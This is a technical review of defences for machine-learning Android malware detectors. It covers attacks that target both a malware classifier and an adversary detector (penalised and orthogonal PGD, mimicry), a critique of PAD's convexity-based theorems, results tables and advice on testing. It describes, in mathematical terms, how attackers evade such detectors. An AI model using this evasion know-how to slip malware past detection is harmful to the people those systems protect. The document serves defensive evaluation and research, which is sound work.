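Mimicry probably succeeds for a different reason. It can change many features, but the result still resembles a normal program. The ICNN system caught exactly as much malware under mimicry as the undefended network did, on both datasets and whether the attacker tried 1, 10 or 30 templates.

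### Attacking both models at once

Researchers working on images had already found that oblivious tests are a poor measure of security. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed attacks for each of ten detection methods and defeated them all. On handwritten digits, a network with an extra class for altered images flagged 98.5% of them when the attacker was unaware of the defence. When the attacker targeted the defended network directly, the attack always succeeded, with only about 10% more distortion than was needed without the defence.

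For malware, the adaptive attacker's problem is to maximise the malware detector's loss while keeping $\psi(x') \le \tau$. PGD's projection can't enforce this condition, because the adversary detector's limit depends on all the features together. The usual solution is to move the condition into the objective as a penalty:

$$\max_{x' \in [\underline{u}, \overline{u}]} \left[F(\theta, x', 1) - \lambda\, \psi(x')\right]$$

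The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the attack prioritises evading the second model relative to the first. At $\lambda = 0$, the attack is oblivious, meaning it ignores the second model. If $\lambda$ is too small, the attack evades the malware detector but the second model flags the input. If it is too large, the second model's score stays low but the malware detector still detects the program.

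Suppose an attacker is choosing among three versions of a program. The malware detector misses any version whose loss exceeds 0.69, and the adversary detector flags any version whose score exceeds 0.5.

| Version | Loss | Score | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 4 | Objective, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Small change | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
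| Large change | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −6.0 |

Only the small change evades both models. With $\lambda = 1$, the attack selects the large change, which the adversary detector flags. With $\lambda = 10$, it selects the original, which the malware detector catches. It selects the small change only if $\lambda$ is between about 3.3 and 4.5. A search over powers of ten would miss that range and make the defence look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues searched for a suitable value between $10^{-5}$ and $10^5$ for each program.

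A fixed $\lambda$ is a problem even when it is well chosen. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that it has to suit every step of the search. Otherwise, the attack keeps lowering the adversary detector's score when it is already low enough, while the classifier still gives the right answer. Their selective attack avoids this by targeting one model at a time. It targets the classifier until the label is wrong, then the adversary detector until it no longer flags the input, and switches back if necessary.

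The two gradients may pull in opposite directions, so that each step undoes the previous one. The orthogonal version removes the part of a step that would affect the other model. If $g_f$ is the gradient of the malware detector's loss and $g_\psi$ the gradient of the adversary detector's score, a step against the malware detector follows

$$g_f - \frac{\langle g_f, g_\psi \rangle}{\|g_\psi\|^2}\, g_\psi$$

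For example, if $g_f = (2, 1)$ and $g_\psi = (1, 0)$, the step follows $(0, 1)$. It changes only the second feature, because increasing the first would raise the score. The score stays nearly constant if the step is small.

Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks to defeat four published image defences, including DLA. DLA's original evaluation had implied that an attacker would succeed at most 13% of the time with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal images. The selective attack succeeded 83% of the time under the same limit on changes, and both versions succeeded every time under a larger, more common limit.

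### What survives an adaptive attack

The Android systems did no better. The next table gives *PAD*'s detection rates (%) on Drebin under attacks that maximised the penalised loss. For comparison, the last column gives AT-MaxMA's rates under the ordinary versions of the same attacks.

| Attack | KDE | DLA | DNN+ | ICNN | AT-MaxMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 80.91 |
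| PGD-ℓ2 | 87.36 | 0.00 | 8.73 | 0.09 | 96.27 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 97.00 | 96.82 | 63.73 | 96.64 | 98.09 |
| Max mixture | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 80.64 |
| Stepwise mixture | 16.36 | 0.00 | 8.64 | 0.00 | 84.09 |

PGD-ℓ1 almost always evaded all four systems. On Malscan, the ICNN system detected 1.23% of malware under this attack and the other three detected none. PGD-ℓ∞ mostly failed, even though it targeted both models, because it changes so many features at once. An evaluator who tested only with PGD-ℓ∞ would have reported detection rates of about 97% for three of these systems.

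The orthogonal attacks produced broadly similar results. They cut DLA's detection rate under PGD-ℓ∞ from 96.82% to 31.73%, but were slightly weaker than the penalised attack against the ICNN under PGD-ℓ2. A defender therefore needs to test with both types of attack.

Attackers often didn't need to know about the second model. Oblivious versions of PGD-ℓ1, BCA and Grosse's attack evaded all four systems within about 20 steps, because they stop once the malware detector gives the wrong answer. Knowledge of the second model did help the stepwise mixture. The ICNN system detected 32.36% of the malware altered by the oblivious version and none altered by the adaptive version.

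Flagging manipulated inputs may not be much easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a system accepts every normal input and, for any change of size up to $\varepsilon$, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this system can serve as a classifier that resists changes of size up to $\varepsilon/2$ and never abstains. The classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of its input for a point that raises no alarm, and outputs that point's label. The search always finds something because the original, unmodified input is within reach. Any point it finds lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the label is right.

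The search is far too slow to use, but researchers can use the theorem to check published claims. For 12 of the 14 detection defences that Tramèr examined, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The theorem assumes a limit on the size of the change, which *PAD*'s attackers don't have, so for malware it can give reason to doubt a claim but can't disprove it.

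Training should assume an attacker who can see both models. By itself, the convex detector added almost nothing under PGD-ℓ1 on Drebin, where the system caught 0.09% of malware. After Li and colleagues trained the same two models jointly against the penalised loss, the system caught 89.72%. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies a similar idea to images, but trains only the adversary detector on attacks aimed at both models.

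Joint training also hardens the malware detector, so we can't tell how much of the increase from 0.09% to 89.72% comes from the second model. AT-MaxMA caught 80.91% under PGD-ℓ1 without an adversary detector. Pairing AT-MaxMA with an ICNN trained only on noise would help separate the two effects, but *PAD* does not include that test.

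## Principled adversarial malware detection and what it guarantees

PAD trains a malware detector and an adversary detector together, against attacks that try to evade both. Li and colleagues call PAD a provable defence because it comes with two theorems, one about the attack search inside training and one about the training as a whole. Both theorems need the adversary detector's score to be a convex function of the input, and much of PAD's design follows from that requirement.

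### The joint training objective

PAD chooses the weights of both models by solving

$$\min_{\theta,\vartheta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta,x,y) + G(\vartheta,x) + \beta_1 F(\theta,x',1) + \beta_2 G(\vartheta,x')\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad x' = \arg\max_{v \in [\underline{u},\overline{u}]} \left[F(\theta,v,1) - \lambda\,\psi(v)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ are the weights of the malware detector and the adversary detector, and $F$ and $G$ are their losses. The first two terms keep both models accurate on ordinary programs. The last two train them on the altered malware $x'$, which the malware detector should label malicious and the adversary detector should flag. The search for $x'$ uses the same penalised objective as an adaptive attacker, so training prepares both models for an attacker who knows them.

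The adversary detector's loss is a cross-entropy: $-\log\psi$ for an altered vector and $-\log(1-\psi)$ for an unaltered one. (The published formula omits the minus signs, without which training would reward wrong answers.)

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In PAD, only $\psi$ is convex, and only in the feature vector, with the weights held fixed. The malware detector's loss is not convex in the features. Neither loss is convex in the weights, so the outer minimisation is the usual non-convex problem of training neural networks.

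### The link to distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the distribution that the training programs come from. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over every distribution within a set distance of it. To fit PAD into this theory, Li and colleagues define the cost of moving a program to a vector $x'$ as

$$C(x') = \max\{0,\ \psi(x') - \tau\}$$

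Moving to a vector that the adversary detector accepts carries no penalty. The distance between two distributions is the least average penalty for turning one into the other (a Wasserstein distance), and the attacker may choose any distribution at distance zero.

This distance is odd because the cost depends only on where a program ends up. A distribution is at distance zero from the training distribution if the adversary detector accepts every program in it, however far each one has moved. The training distribution is at a nonzero distance from itself, since about 5% of ordinary programs score above $\tau$.

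Li and colleagues then convert the distance limit into the penalty $\lambda\psi$. They justify the conversion with Slater's condition, which requires at least one distribution whose distance is strictly below the limit. No such distribution exists here, because the limit is zero and the cost is never negative. Their result also covers only vectors that score at or above $\tau$, whereas an attacker needs one that scores at or below it.

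A weaker result holds without any of this machinery. If the adversary detector accepts $x'$, then $\psi(x') \le \tau$, so adding $\lambda(\tau - \psi(x'))$ to the loss can only raise it. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$F(\theta,x',1) \;\le\; \max_{v \in [\underline{u},\overline{u}]}\left[F(\theta,v,1) - \lambda\psi(v)\right] + \lambda\tau$$

A defender who could compute this maximum exactly would have an upper bound on the loss of every attack that gets past the adversary detector. If the bound for a program were below 0.69, the two detectors together would stop every permitted version of it.

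The ceiling can be loose. The earlier example had three versions of a program, with losses of 0.1, 1.0 and 3.0 and scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and the adversary detector's threshold was 0.5. The highest loss among the accepted versions is 1.0, but the ceiling is 2.6 with $\lambda = 1$, 1.8 with $\lambda = 4$ and 4.1 with $\lambda = 10$. Even the lowest ceiling, at a $\lambda$ of about 3.3, is 1.67.

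### How a convex score can leave a single peak

The upper bound is useful only if the defender can find the true maximum of the network's loss, which usually has many peaks. PAD's central idea is to subtract a large enough multiple of a convex function from the loss, which can leave only one peak.

Suppose the loss never curves upwards by more than $L$ in any direction, where curvature means the second derivative. Suppose also that $\psi$ curves upwards by at least $M > 0$ in every direction, a property called strong convexity. In terms of the matrices of second derivatives,

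$$\nabla^2 F \preceq L\,I, \quad \nabla^2 \psi \succeq M\,I \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla^2 (F - \lambda\psi) \preceq (L - \lambda M)\,I$$

If $\lambda M > L$, the right-hand side is negative and the objective curves downwards everywhere. It then has a single peak over the box, so a search that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower one.

For example, let the loss be $\sin x$, which has infinitely many peaks, and let $\psi(x) = x^2/2$. Both $L$ and $M$ are 1, so the penalized loss has a single peak for any $\lambda$ above 1. With $\lambda = 3$, that peak is at about $x = 0.32$, where the unpenalized loss is only 0.31. The nearest peak of the unpenalized loss is at about $x = 1.57$, where it reaches 1. The penalty makes the search easy but leads it to a much less damaging input.

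A defender therefore wants $\lambda$ large enough to make the objective concave but no larger. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 in preliminary experiments and chose $\lambda = 1$ for both datasets. They report neither $L$ nor $M$, so they don't show directly that this value meets the condition.

### Building the two networks

The condition needs a finite $L$, which rules out ReLU, the usual activation function in the malware detector. ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and its curvature there has no limit. Li and colleagues replaced it with the exponential linear unit (ELU):

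$$\mathrm{ELU}(t) = \begin{cases} t & t > 0 \\ e^{t} - 1 & t \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Its slope rises smoothly to 1 as $t$ approaches zero from below. In their preliminary experiments, the change slightly reduced detection accuracy.

The adversary detector is an ICNN, whose layers compute

$$z_1 = \sigma(W x + b_1), \qquad z_{i+1} = \sigma(A_i z_i + B_i x + b_{i+1}), \qquad A_i \ge 0$$

The first layer takes weighted sums of the features, which are linear and therefore convex. The activation $\sigma$ is convex and never decreases, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function. The next layer sums the previous layer's outputs using the weights $A_i$, which can't be negative because multiplying a convex function by a negative number makes it concave. The layer also receives the original features through $B_i$, whose weights can have any sign because adding a linear term doesn't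 affect convexity. The same argument applies to every later layer, so the final output is convex.

Two units are enough to show the effect. If one receives $t$ and the other $-t$, their outputs sum to $|t| + e^{-|t|} - 1$. This function is convex with its minimum at $t = 0$, so the score rises as $t$ moves away from zero in either direction.

The ICNN that Li and colleagues used has two hidden layers of 200 units and takes 10,000 features as input. It has about 4 million weights, roughly twice as many as the malware detector, and only about 1% of them have to be non-negative. The usual way to enforce this is to reset negative weights to zero after each update, but the published training algorithm doesn't list that step. Siahkoohi and Thatipelli (2026), in *A Lift for Input-Convex Neural Network Training*, point out that the classical convergence guarantees for this method don't carry over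 to non-smooth ICNNs. ELU avoids that problem, but PAD's convergence theorem covers only the malware detector's weights, which can be negative.

Li and colleagues list the sigmoid as an alternative activation, but the argument would fail with it because the sigmoid curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. For example, at inputs of 0, 2 and 4 it gives 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the middle value is above the 0.74 that a straight line between the outer two would give.

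A sigmoid on the output causes a similar problem. The loss $G$ contains $\log\psi$ and $\log(1-\psi)$, so $\psi$ must lie between 0 and 1, which normally requires a sigmoid. The sigmoid preserves order, so the region that the adversary detector accepts would still be convex, but $\psi$ itself would generally not be. The penalty would also be weak, because with $\lambda = 1$ it could never exceed 1, while the malware loss has no upper limit. A defender can avoid both problems by using the raw output as $\psi$ in the search and applying the sigmoid only inside $G$, but the paper's equations use the same $\psi$ in both places.

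### Training with the stepwise mixture

PAD-SMA, the version that Li and colleagues tested, uses the stepwise mixture as its inner maximizer. For each batch of 128 programs, training proceeds as follows:

1. Make noisy copies of the programs, as for the standalone ICNN.
2. For each malicious program, run 50 steps of the stepwise mixture on $F - \lambda\psi$.
3. Update both networks on the original programs, the noisy copies and the altered malware.

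The weight $\beta_2$ was 1 on both datasets, and $\beta_1$ was 0.1 on Drebin and 0.01 on Malscan. Training took 50 passes through the data on Drebin and 80 on Malscan. Li and colleagues trained the adversary detector on unrounded vectors so that it would treat fractional features as a sign of manipulation.

Convexity limits how well it can do that. If $\psi$ accepts two programs, it must also accept every blend of them:

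$$\psi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\psi(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi(b) \le \tau$$

If a convex adversary detector accepts a malicious app and a benign app, it must also accept the point halfway between their feature vectors. That point has a value of 0.5 for every feature on which the two apps differ, so no real app could have this vector.

### The first theorem: how close the search gets

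Write $J = F - \lambda\psi$ for the search objective, $x^*$ for its true maximum over the box, and $x'$ for the vector that the search reaches after $T$ steps over $d$ features. If $K$ is the most that $\psi$ curves upwards in any direction and $\lambda M > L$, Theorem 1 gives

$$\frac{J(x^*) - J(x')}{J(x^*) - J(x)} \le \exp\left(-\frac{T}{d}\,\kappa\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda M - L}{\lambda K + L}$$

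The left-hand side is the share of the original gap that remains. In the proof, smoothness guarantees that each step raises the objective by an amount that depends on the gradient, and strong concavity guarantees that the gradient is large whenever the gap is large. Each step therefore closes at least a fraction $\kappa/d$ of the remaining gap.

Because $K$ can't be smaller than $M$, $\kappa$ is always below 1. With 50 steps and 10,000 features, the right-hand side is at least $\exp(-0.005)$, or about 0.995, so the theorem guarantees that training closes at most about 0.5% of the gap between the original program and the optimal attack. Guaranteeing 99% would take at least 46,000 steps, or about 138,000 if $\kappa$ were one third, which happens when $\lambda M = 2L$ and $\psi$ curves equally in all directions.

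The search can do far better than this bound, which has to hold even for the least favourable objective that meets the assumptions. The stepwise mixture left the undefended network detecting no malware on either dataset. The bound is weak partly because the proof takes the factor $d$ from PGD-ℓ1, which changes one feature at a time. If the gradient is equally steep for all 10,000 features, each feature accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the gradient's squared length.

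The standard analysis of an ℓ2 step has no factor that depends on $d$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, it would guarantee that 50 steps close more than 99% of the gap. The same guarantee could hold for the stepwise mixture if it used suitable step sizes and compared unrounded vectors. A better proof could therefore remove the dependence on $d$, but it would still need $\lambda M > L$.

The proof also applies to a slightly different algorithm from PAD-SMA. It assumes that steps shrink as the gradient does, whereas PAD-SMA's steps have fixed lengths and can jump back and forth over a peak. If the peak is at 0 and the search is at 0.25, a step of 0.5 takes it to −0.25, and the next step takes it back. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed step size doesn't always apply and argue that other sizes would give similar but less elegant results. The proof also leaves out the box. If the feature with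 the steepest gradient is already at its limit, projection undoes the whole ℓ1 step, but the step still counts as progress in the proof.

### Whether the objective is really concave

The more basic problem is that the ICNN as described is not strongly convex. Its two hidden layers depend on the input only through 400 weighted sums of the features, 200 in each layer. With 10,000 features, about 9,600 independent directions of change leave all of those sums fixed. Along these directions, $\psi$ changes linearly or not at all, so the smallest curvature $M$ is zero, and no value of $\lambda$ can make $\lambda M$ exceed a positive $L$.

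The objective could still be concave if $\psi$ curved enough wherever the loss curves upwards. But the malware detector's 200 weighted sums will generally differ from the ICNN's 400. If the loss curves upwards in a direction that doesn't affect the ICNN's output, no $\lambda$ can remove that curvature. Even in directions that do affect the output, the ICNN's curvature can be close to zero. The curvature of the two-unit bowl is $e^{-|t|}$, which falls from 1 at the centre to 0.007 at $t = 5$.

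The standard ICNN with ReLU activations has the same weakness in a stronger form. Liu and Hu (2026) explain in *SOC-ICNN* that it can represent only functions made of flat pieces, so they add curvature explicitly. PAD could do something similar by adding to $\psi$ a small multiple of the squared distance from a fixed point. The PAD paper's illustration of how $\lambda$ produces a single peak uses this kind of quadratic for $\psi$ instead of a network.

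Li and colleagues tested whether the objective is concave by computing the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives for 100 random test programs from each dataset. These eigenvalues give the objective's curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and a concave function has no positive ones at any point. Most of the averaged eigenvalues were close to zero, as expected from the layer sizes. PAD-SMA also had large negative eigenvalues, whereas the undefended network had small positive ones.

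On Malscan, however, PAD-SMA still had some positive eigenvalues, so the objective was not concave at some of the programs and Theorem 1 does not apply to it. Li and colleagues note that PAD-SMA was robust on Malscan anyway, which suggests that its robustness doesn't depend on the theorem.

The Drebin result is more favourable, but it describes curvature only at the programs themselves, while the theorem needs concavity throughout the box that the search explores. Averaging also makes exceptions hard to see, because one program with an eigenvalue of 1 adds only 0.01 to an average over 100 programs. If the random draw ignored labels, only about 12 of the 100 Drebin apps were malware, and the search alters only malware.

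Even true concavity would not guarantee finding the best feature values for a real program, because those features must be 0 or 1. For example, the objective $-(x_1 + x_2 - 0.9)^2$ is concave. Starting from (0, 0), a gradient search moves both features equally and reaches a maximum at (0.45, 0.45). Rounding then gives (0, 0), where the objective is −0.81, but at (1, 0) it is −0.01.

This difficulty is general. For a yes-or-no feature, $x^2 = x$, so subtracting a multiple of $x^2 - x$ from the objective doesn't change its value at any real program. Subtracting enough of it makes any quadratic objective concave, but the search over zeros and ones is still just as hard. In the journal version of the paper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal vector is typically hard to calculate and that training uses a suboptimal one.

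### An attacker's choice of λ

Training uses $\lambda = 1$, but an attacker can try many values or use a method that needs none, such as attacking one model at a time. Whether an altered program evades the pair doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

Li and colleagues argue that hardening the malware detector makes its loss smoother, and they expect this to force the attacker to use a larger $\lambda$. With a smaller $\lambda$, the attacker's objective would be non-concave, but attackers routinely evade ordinary networks by searching non-concave objectives.

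The difference in $\lambda$ would not matter if training found the exact maximum, because the upper bound on the loss holds for every accepted vector, however the attacker found it. With an approximate search, training covers only the vectors that the search reaches with one value of $\lambda$. In their tests, Li and colleagues let the attacks search for a suitable $\lambda$ for each program.

### The second theorem: where training ends up

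Theorem 2 concerns the outer minimisation. Let $H(\theta)$ be the average loss on optimally altered examples. After $N$ updates of the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the proof gives a bound of the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla H(\theta^{(j)})\right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{a}{\sqrt{N}} + 2\hat{c}$$

The constant $a$ depends on the starting loss, the smoothness of $H$ and the noise from training on small batches. The term $\hat{c}$ measures the error from the imperfect inner search. (The published statement has the length of the gradient where the proof bounds its square.)

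The first term halves when the number of updates quadruples. The second term doesn't shrink with more training, and it contains the factor $\exp(-T\kappa/d)$ from Theorem 1. That factor is 1 with no search and at best 0.995 with PAD-SMA's 50 steps. The theorem's worst-case guarantee of how close training gets to its goal is therefore barely better for the stepwise mixture than for unaltered malware. The second term also has $\lambda M - L$ in its denominator, so it becomes very large when the objective is only just concave.

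Even if $\hat{c}$ were zero, the theorem would guarantee only that training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the weights have almost no effect on the loss. A stationary point can be a poor solution. For example, the gradient is exactly zero for a network whose weights and hidden-layer biases are all zero and whose output bias matches the share of malware in the training data. This network is useless as a detector because it gives every program the same probability of being malware.

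The theorem describes how training behaves, but it does not guarantee a minimum detection rate or that the detector will catch any particular program. It also assumes SGD with a fixed learning rate, whereas Li and colleagues trained their detectors with Adam.

### Detection rates under attack

The experiments support PAD-SMA much better than the theorems do. The table compares its detection rates, in percent, with those of AT-MaxMA, which has no adversary detector. The attacks on PAD-SMA targeted both of its models, and its rates count abstentions as detections.

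| Attack | Drebin: AT-MaxMA | Drebin: PAD-SMA | Malscan: AT-MaxMA | Malscan: PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA | 87.64 | 93.00 | 77.03 | 89.32 |
| PGD-ℓ1 | 80.91 | 89.72 | 71.68 | 84.87 |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 96.27 | 97.18 | 81.55 | 95.90 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 98.09 | 97.46 | 99.52 | 99.45 |
| Max | 80.64 | 89.09 | 61.77 | 85.26 |
| Iterative max | 69.64 | 88.73 | 47.07 | 83.45 |
| Stepwise | 84.09 | 94.46 | 78.36 | 97.48 |
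| Mimicry, 1 template | 90.27 | 94.18 | 82.48 | 83.68 |
| Mimicry, 10 templates | 74.27 | 81.18 | 60.71 | 59.94 |
| Mimicry, 30 templates | 70.64 | 74.27 | 52.48 | 53.68 |

The largest gain is under the iterative max attack. On Drebin, PAD-SMA caught 976 of 1,100 malicious apps, and AT-MaxMA caught 766. On Malscan, PAD-SMA caught 83.45% and AT-MaxMA 47.07%. Repeating the max attack lowered AT-MaxMA's detection rate by 11 points on Drebin and 15 on Malscan, but PAD-SMA's by less than 2 points on either.

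Li and colleagues attribute this to guaranteed convergence. If the search objective has a single peak, an attack that has reached it gains nothing from further rounds. The pattern fits that explanation, but the positive eigenvalues on Malscan count against it, and PAD-SMA held up there too. Training on a mixture that switches between attacks at every step may by itself explain why repeated switching no longer helps the attacker.

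The mimicry results are harder to reconcile with a guarantee. Mimicry doesn't use gradients, but its vectors come from the same box, so a detector that reliably resisted the worst vector in the box would also resist them. Yet with 30 benign templates, mimicry got 46% of Malscan malware past PAD-SMA, and with 10 templates PAD-SMA did slightly worse than AT-MaxMA. Either the search during training missed such vectors or the networks could not learn to catch them.

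Comparing two versions of the mimicry attack gives some idea of how much the adversary detector contributes. When an attacker using 30 templates didn't know about the adversary detector, PAD-SMA caught 81.27% on Drebin and 65.45% on Malscan. When the attacker could query both models, the rates fell to 74.27% and 53.68%.

### Which part of PAD-SMA helps

PAD-SMA differs from AT-MaxMA in both its attack mixture and its second model. Separating the effects of these differences would require at least two more detectors, one trained against the stepwise mixture without the second model and one with both models trained against the max mixture. The paper includes neither, and its supplement contains only proofs, an example of altered code and running times.

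On Drebin, PAD-SMA also gave attacked malware a training weight of 0.1, ten times AT-MaxMA's 0.01. When Li and colleagues raised PAD-SMA's weight to 1 and retrained it, detection under mimicry with 30 templates rose from 74.27% to 85.27%, while the F1 score on ordinary programs fell from 90.43% to 78.06%. Some of PAD-SMA's advantage on Drebin may therefore come from its higher weight. On Malscan, both detectors used 0.01, so the weight can't explain the 36-point gain under the iterative max.

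Tuning may also have affected the comparison. Li, Cui and colleagues write in the notes to their code for *Principled Adversarial Malware Detection* that they did not tune their models very carefully for robustness or accuracy. More careful tuning could improve PAD-SMA, AT-MaxMA or both.

### The cost on ordinary programs

The next table gives error rates and F1 scores, in percent, for the malware detectors on unaltered programs, without their adversary detectors.

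| Detector | Drebin: missed malware | Drebin: false alarms | Drebin: F1 | Malscan: missed malware | Malscan: false alarms | Malscan: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.64 | 0.45 | 96.45 | 1.87 | 2.73 | 97.73 |
| AT-MaxMA | 1.73 | 3.11 | 88.46 | 0.39 | 8.84 | 95.65 |
| PAD-SMA | 2.45 | 2.36 | 90.43 | 0.42 | 8.58 | 95.75 |

PAD-SMA was more robust than AT-MaxMA and raised slightly fewer false alarms on both datasets. It still raised many more than a detector with no defence. On the 8,467 benign apps in the Drebin test set, false alarms rose from about 38 to 200. On Malscan, PAD-SMA wrongly flagged about one benign app in 12. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.55 percentage points on Drebin and 2.16 on Malscan.

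The adversary detector did little to offset these errors. Li and colleagues dropped the programs it flagged and measured performance on the rest. On Drebin, setting the threshold to reject 10% of validation programs instead of 1% raised accuracy from 97.79% to 98.14% but lowered F1 from 90.82% to 79.54%. They suggest that joint training made the adversary detector more likely to flag unaltered malware than benign apps. Dropping flagged programs would then remove mostly malware and leave malware that looks more like benign software.

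F1 fell partly because the test discarded programs that both models flagged, which PAD's decision rule would count as malware. Still, if the adversary detector responds to ordinary malware, its score doesn't measure only how manipulated a program looks. That makes it harder to interpret $\psi$ as a distance from normal programs, because the normal population includes unaltered malware.

PAD-SMA took the longest of the defences to train because it runs three kinds of step and updates two networks. Screening an app is fairly quick, averaging 1.72 seconds for Drebin apps and 8.91 seconds for Malscan apps on one processor core. Most of that time is spent extracting features.

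### Guarantees about individual programs

Unlike PAD, some designs guarantee that a particular malicious program will stay detected after certain changes. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues) builds the classifier itself around an input-convex neural network (ICNN) to certify its decisions for one sensitive class. The method is meant for problems like malware detection, where attackers only want to turn positives into negatives.

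The guarantee relies on a property of convex functions: they never fall below their tangents. If the classifier's score is convex, its value and gradient at one program give a lower limit on its value everywhere else. Suppose programs scoring above 0 count as malicious, and one malicious program scores 3. If the tangent falls by at most 0.5 for each feature an attacker changes, the score stays at 0.5 or more after any five changes. The defender can calculate this for each program without searching for attacks. PAD makes the second model convex instead, which simplifies the search but puts no lower limit on the malware detector's score.

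Monotone detectors, whose score never falls when a feature is added, protect against any number of additions. A recent example is MalSets, which Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) introduced in *More Is Never Less*. It works in three stages:

1. A text encoder and a small network convert each feature of an app, such as a permission name, into a list of numbers.
2. MalSets takes the largest value in each position across all the app's features.
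3. A final network whose output can't fall when its inputs rise turns these values into a score.

Suppose an app has two features with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). Taking the maximum in each position gives (0.9, 0.4). Adding a benign-looking feature with the values (0.1, 0.3) doesn't change this result, and no added feature can lower either number. An ordinary network's first layer sums the contributions of the features instead, so enough benign-looking features can outweigh the malicious ones.

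If MalSets detects an app, it also detects every version made by adding features, even when the attacker knows all the model's weights. This guarantee follows from the model's structure alone, so it does not require approximating an inner search or checking a condition on curvature. In tests on a dataset of 224,965 Google Play apps, none of five families of attack evaded MalSets.

This protection has usually made monotone detectors less accurate, because they can't treat a feature common in benign apps as evidence that an app is benign. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier design that lost about 13% of its detection rate. They report that MalSets avoids this loss because its first stage can still learn freely from benign features, and that it had the highest F1 score under attack of all the detectors they compared.

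The guarantee does not cover feature removal. In the example, hiding the first feature lowers the maximum from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.4), which may be enough to evade detection. Herzog and colleagues treat removal and obfuscation as feasible but outside the scope of their work. PAD-SMA trains against attackers who can hide API calls as well as add features, but no theorem guarantees that it will catch them.

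## Testing the trained detector with stronger and unseen attacks

PAD's theorems don't guarantee a minimum detection rate, so a defender has to estimate a detector's robustness by attacking it. The measured evasion rate is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because a successful attack proves that an evading vector exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Testing with weak attacks can therefore overestimate the detector's robustness.

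### How to run the test

1. Keep some attacks out of training, and choose ones that search differently from those in it. BCA is a poor choice for a detector trained on PGD-ℓ1, because it is the same search restricted to additions.
2. Run every attack for far more steps than in training, until extra steps stop helping.
3. Tune the step sizes and penalties to each defence. Settings that work on an undefended network can stall on a hardened one.
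4. If the defence includes an adversary detector, attack both models and count only the programs that get past both.
5. Choose a rounding method that preserves as many of the attack's successes as possible, and check each success on the rounded vector.
6. Record how many features each successful attack changed, and report the evasion rate at several limits.

The results of several attacks can then go into one curve. For program $i$, let $d_a(i)$ be the number of features that attack $a$ changed to evade the detector, or infinity if it failed. The share of $n$ programs that at least one attack gets through with at most $k$ changes is

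$$E(k) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\left\{\, i : \min_a d_a(i) \le k \,\right\}$$

This share cannot fall as the evaluator allows more changes or adds more attacks. It also distinguishes detectors that look alike when changes are unlimited, such as one that fails after 4 changes and one that fails after 30.

Li and Li's results show how much a single held-out attack can matter. Their training mixture did not include GDKDE, which steers malware towards benign apps. On Androzoo, adding GDKDE to the iterative max attack cut dADE-MA's detection rate from 72.75% to 30.13% and ADE-MA's from 59.63% to 36.50%, so ADE-MA looks like the better ensemble only when GDKDE is included.

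The number of attack steps can also change how detectors rank. Li and Li found that dADE-MA improved on ADE-MA under PGD-ℓ1 and similar attacks mainly after about 60 steps. PGD-ℓ1 ran for 50 steps in training, so a 50-step test would have missed most of the difference.

### Signs of weak attacks in PAD's results

Li and colleagues tested PAD-SMA with 18 adaptive attacks, and their Malscan results contain several signs that some of the searches fell short.

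PAD-SMA caught 97.48% of 3,100 malicious apps under the stepwise mixture but 84.87% under PGD-ℓ1 alone. The mixture can take the ℓ1 direction at every step, so it could in principle reproduce PGD-ℓ1. It was weaker than PGD-ℓ1, so it did not find the worst case. The step counts may explain some of this gap, since the mixture took 100 steps and PGD-ℓ1 took 500. Whatever the cause, 97.48% is a poor estimate of how PAD-SMA would fare against a well-run mixture. The mixture was also weaker than PGD-ℓ1 on Drebin, where the detection rates were 94.46% and 89.72%.

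The max mixture contains PGD-ℓ1 too, yet PAD-SMA caught 85.26% of apps under the mixture, about 12 apps more than under PGD-ℓ1 alone. This small gap probably arises because the mixture keeps only the version of each app with the highest penalised loss. The adversary detector may flag that version when a discarded one would have evaded both models. $E(k)$ avoids this problem by counting a program as missed if any attack gets it through.

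PAD-SMA caught 99.65% of Malscan malware under each of the five orthogonal attacks, the same as with no attack, and its detection rate on Drebin was also unchanged. Li and colleagues credit the concave loss and the attacks' use of the same scoring rule. But PGD-ℓ1 had already found versions of hundreds of these apps that evade detection, and the orthogonal attacks missed them.

One possible reason is that joint training aligned the two models' gradients. An orthogonal attack removes the part of one model's gradient that lies along the other's. If the malware detector's gradient is (2, 1) and the adversary detector's is (4, 2), the two point in the same direction, so the attack has no step left to take.

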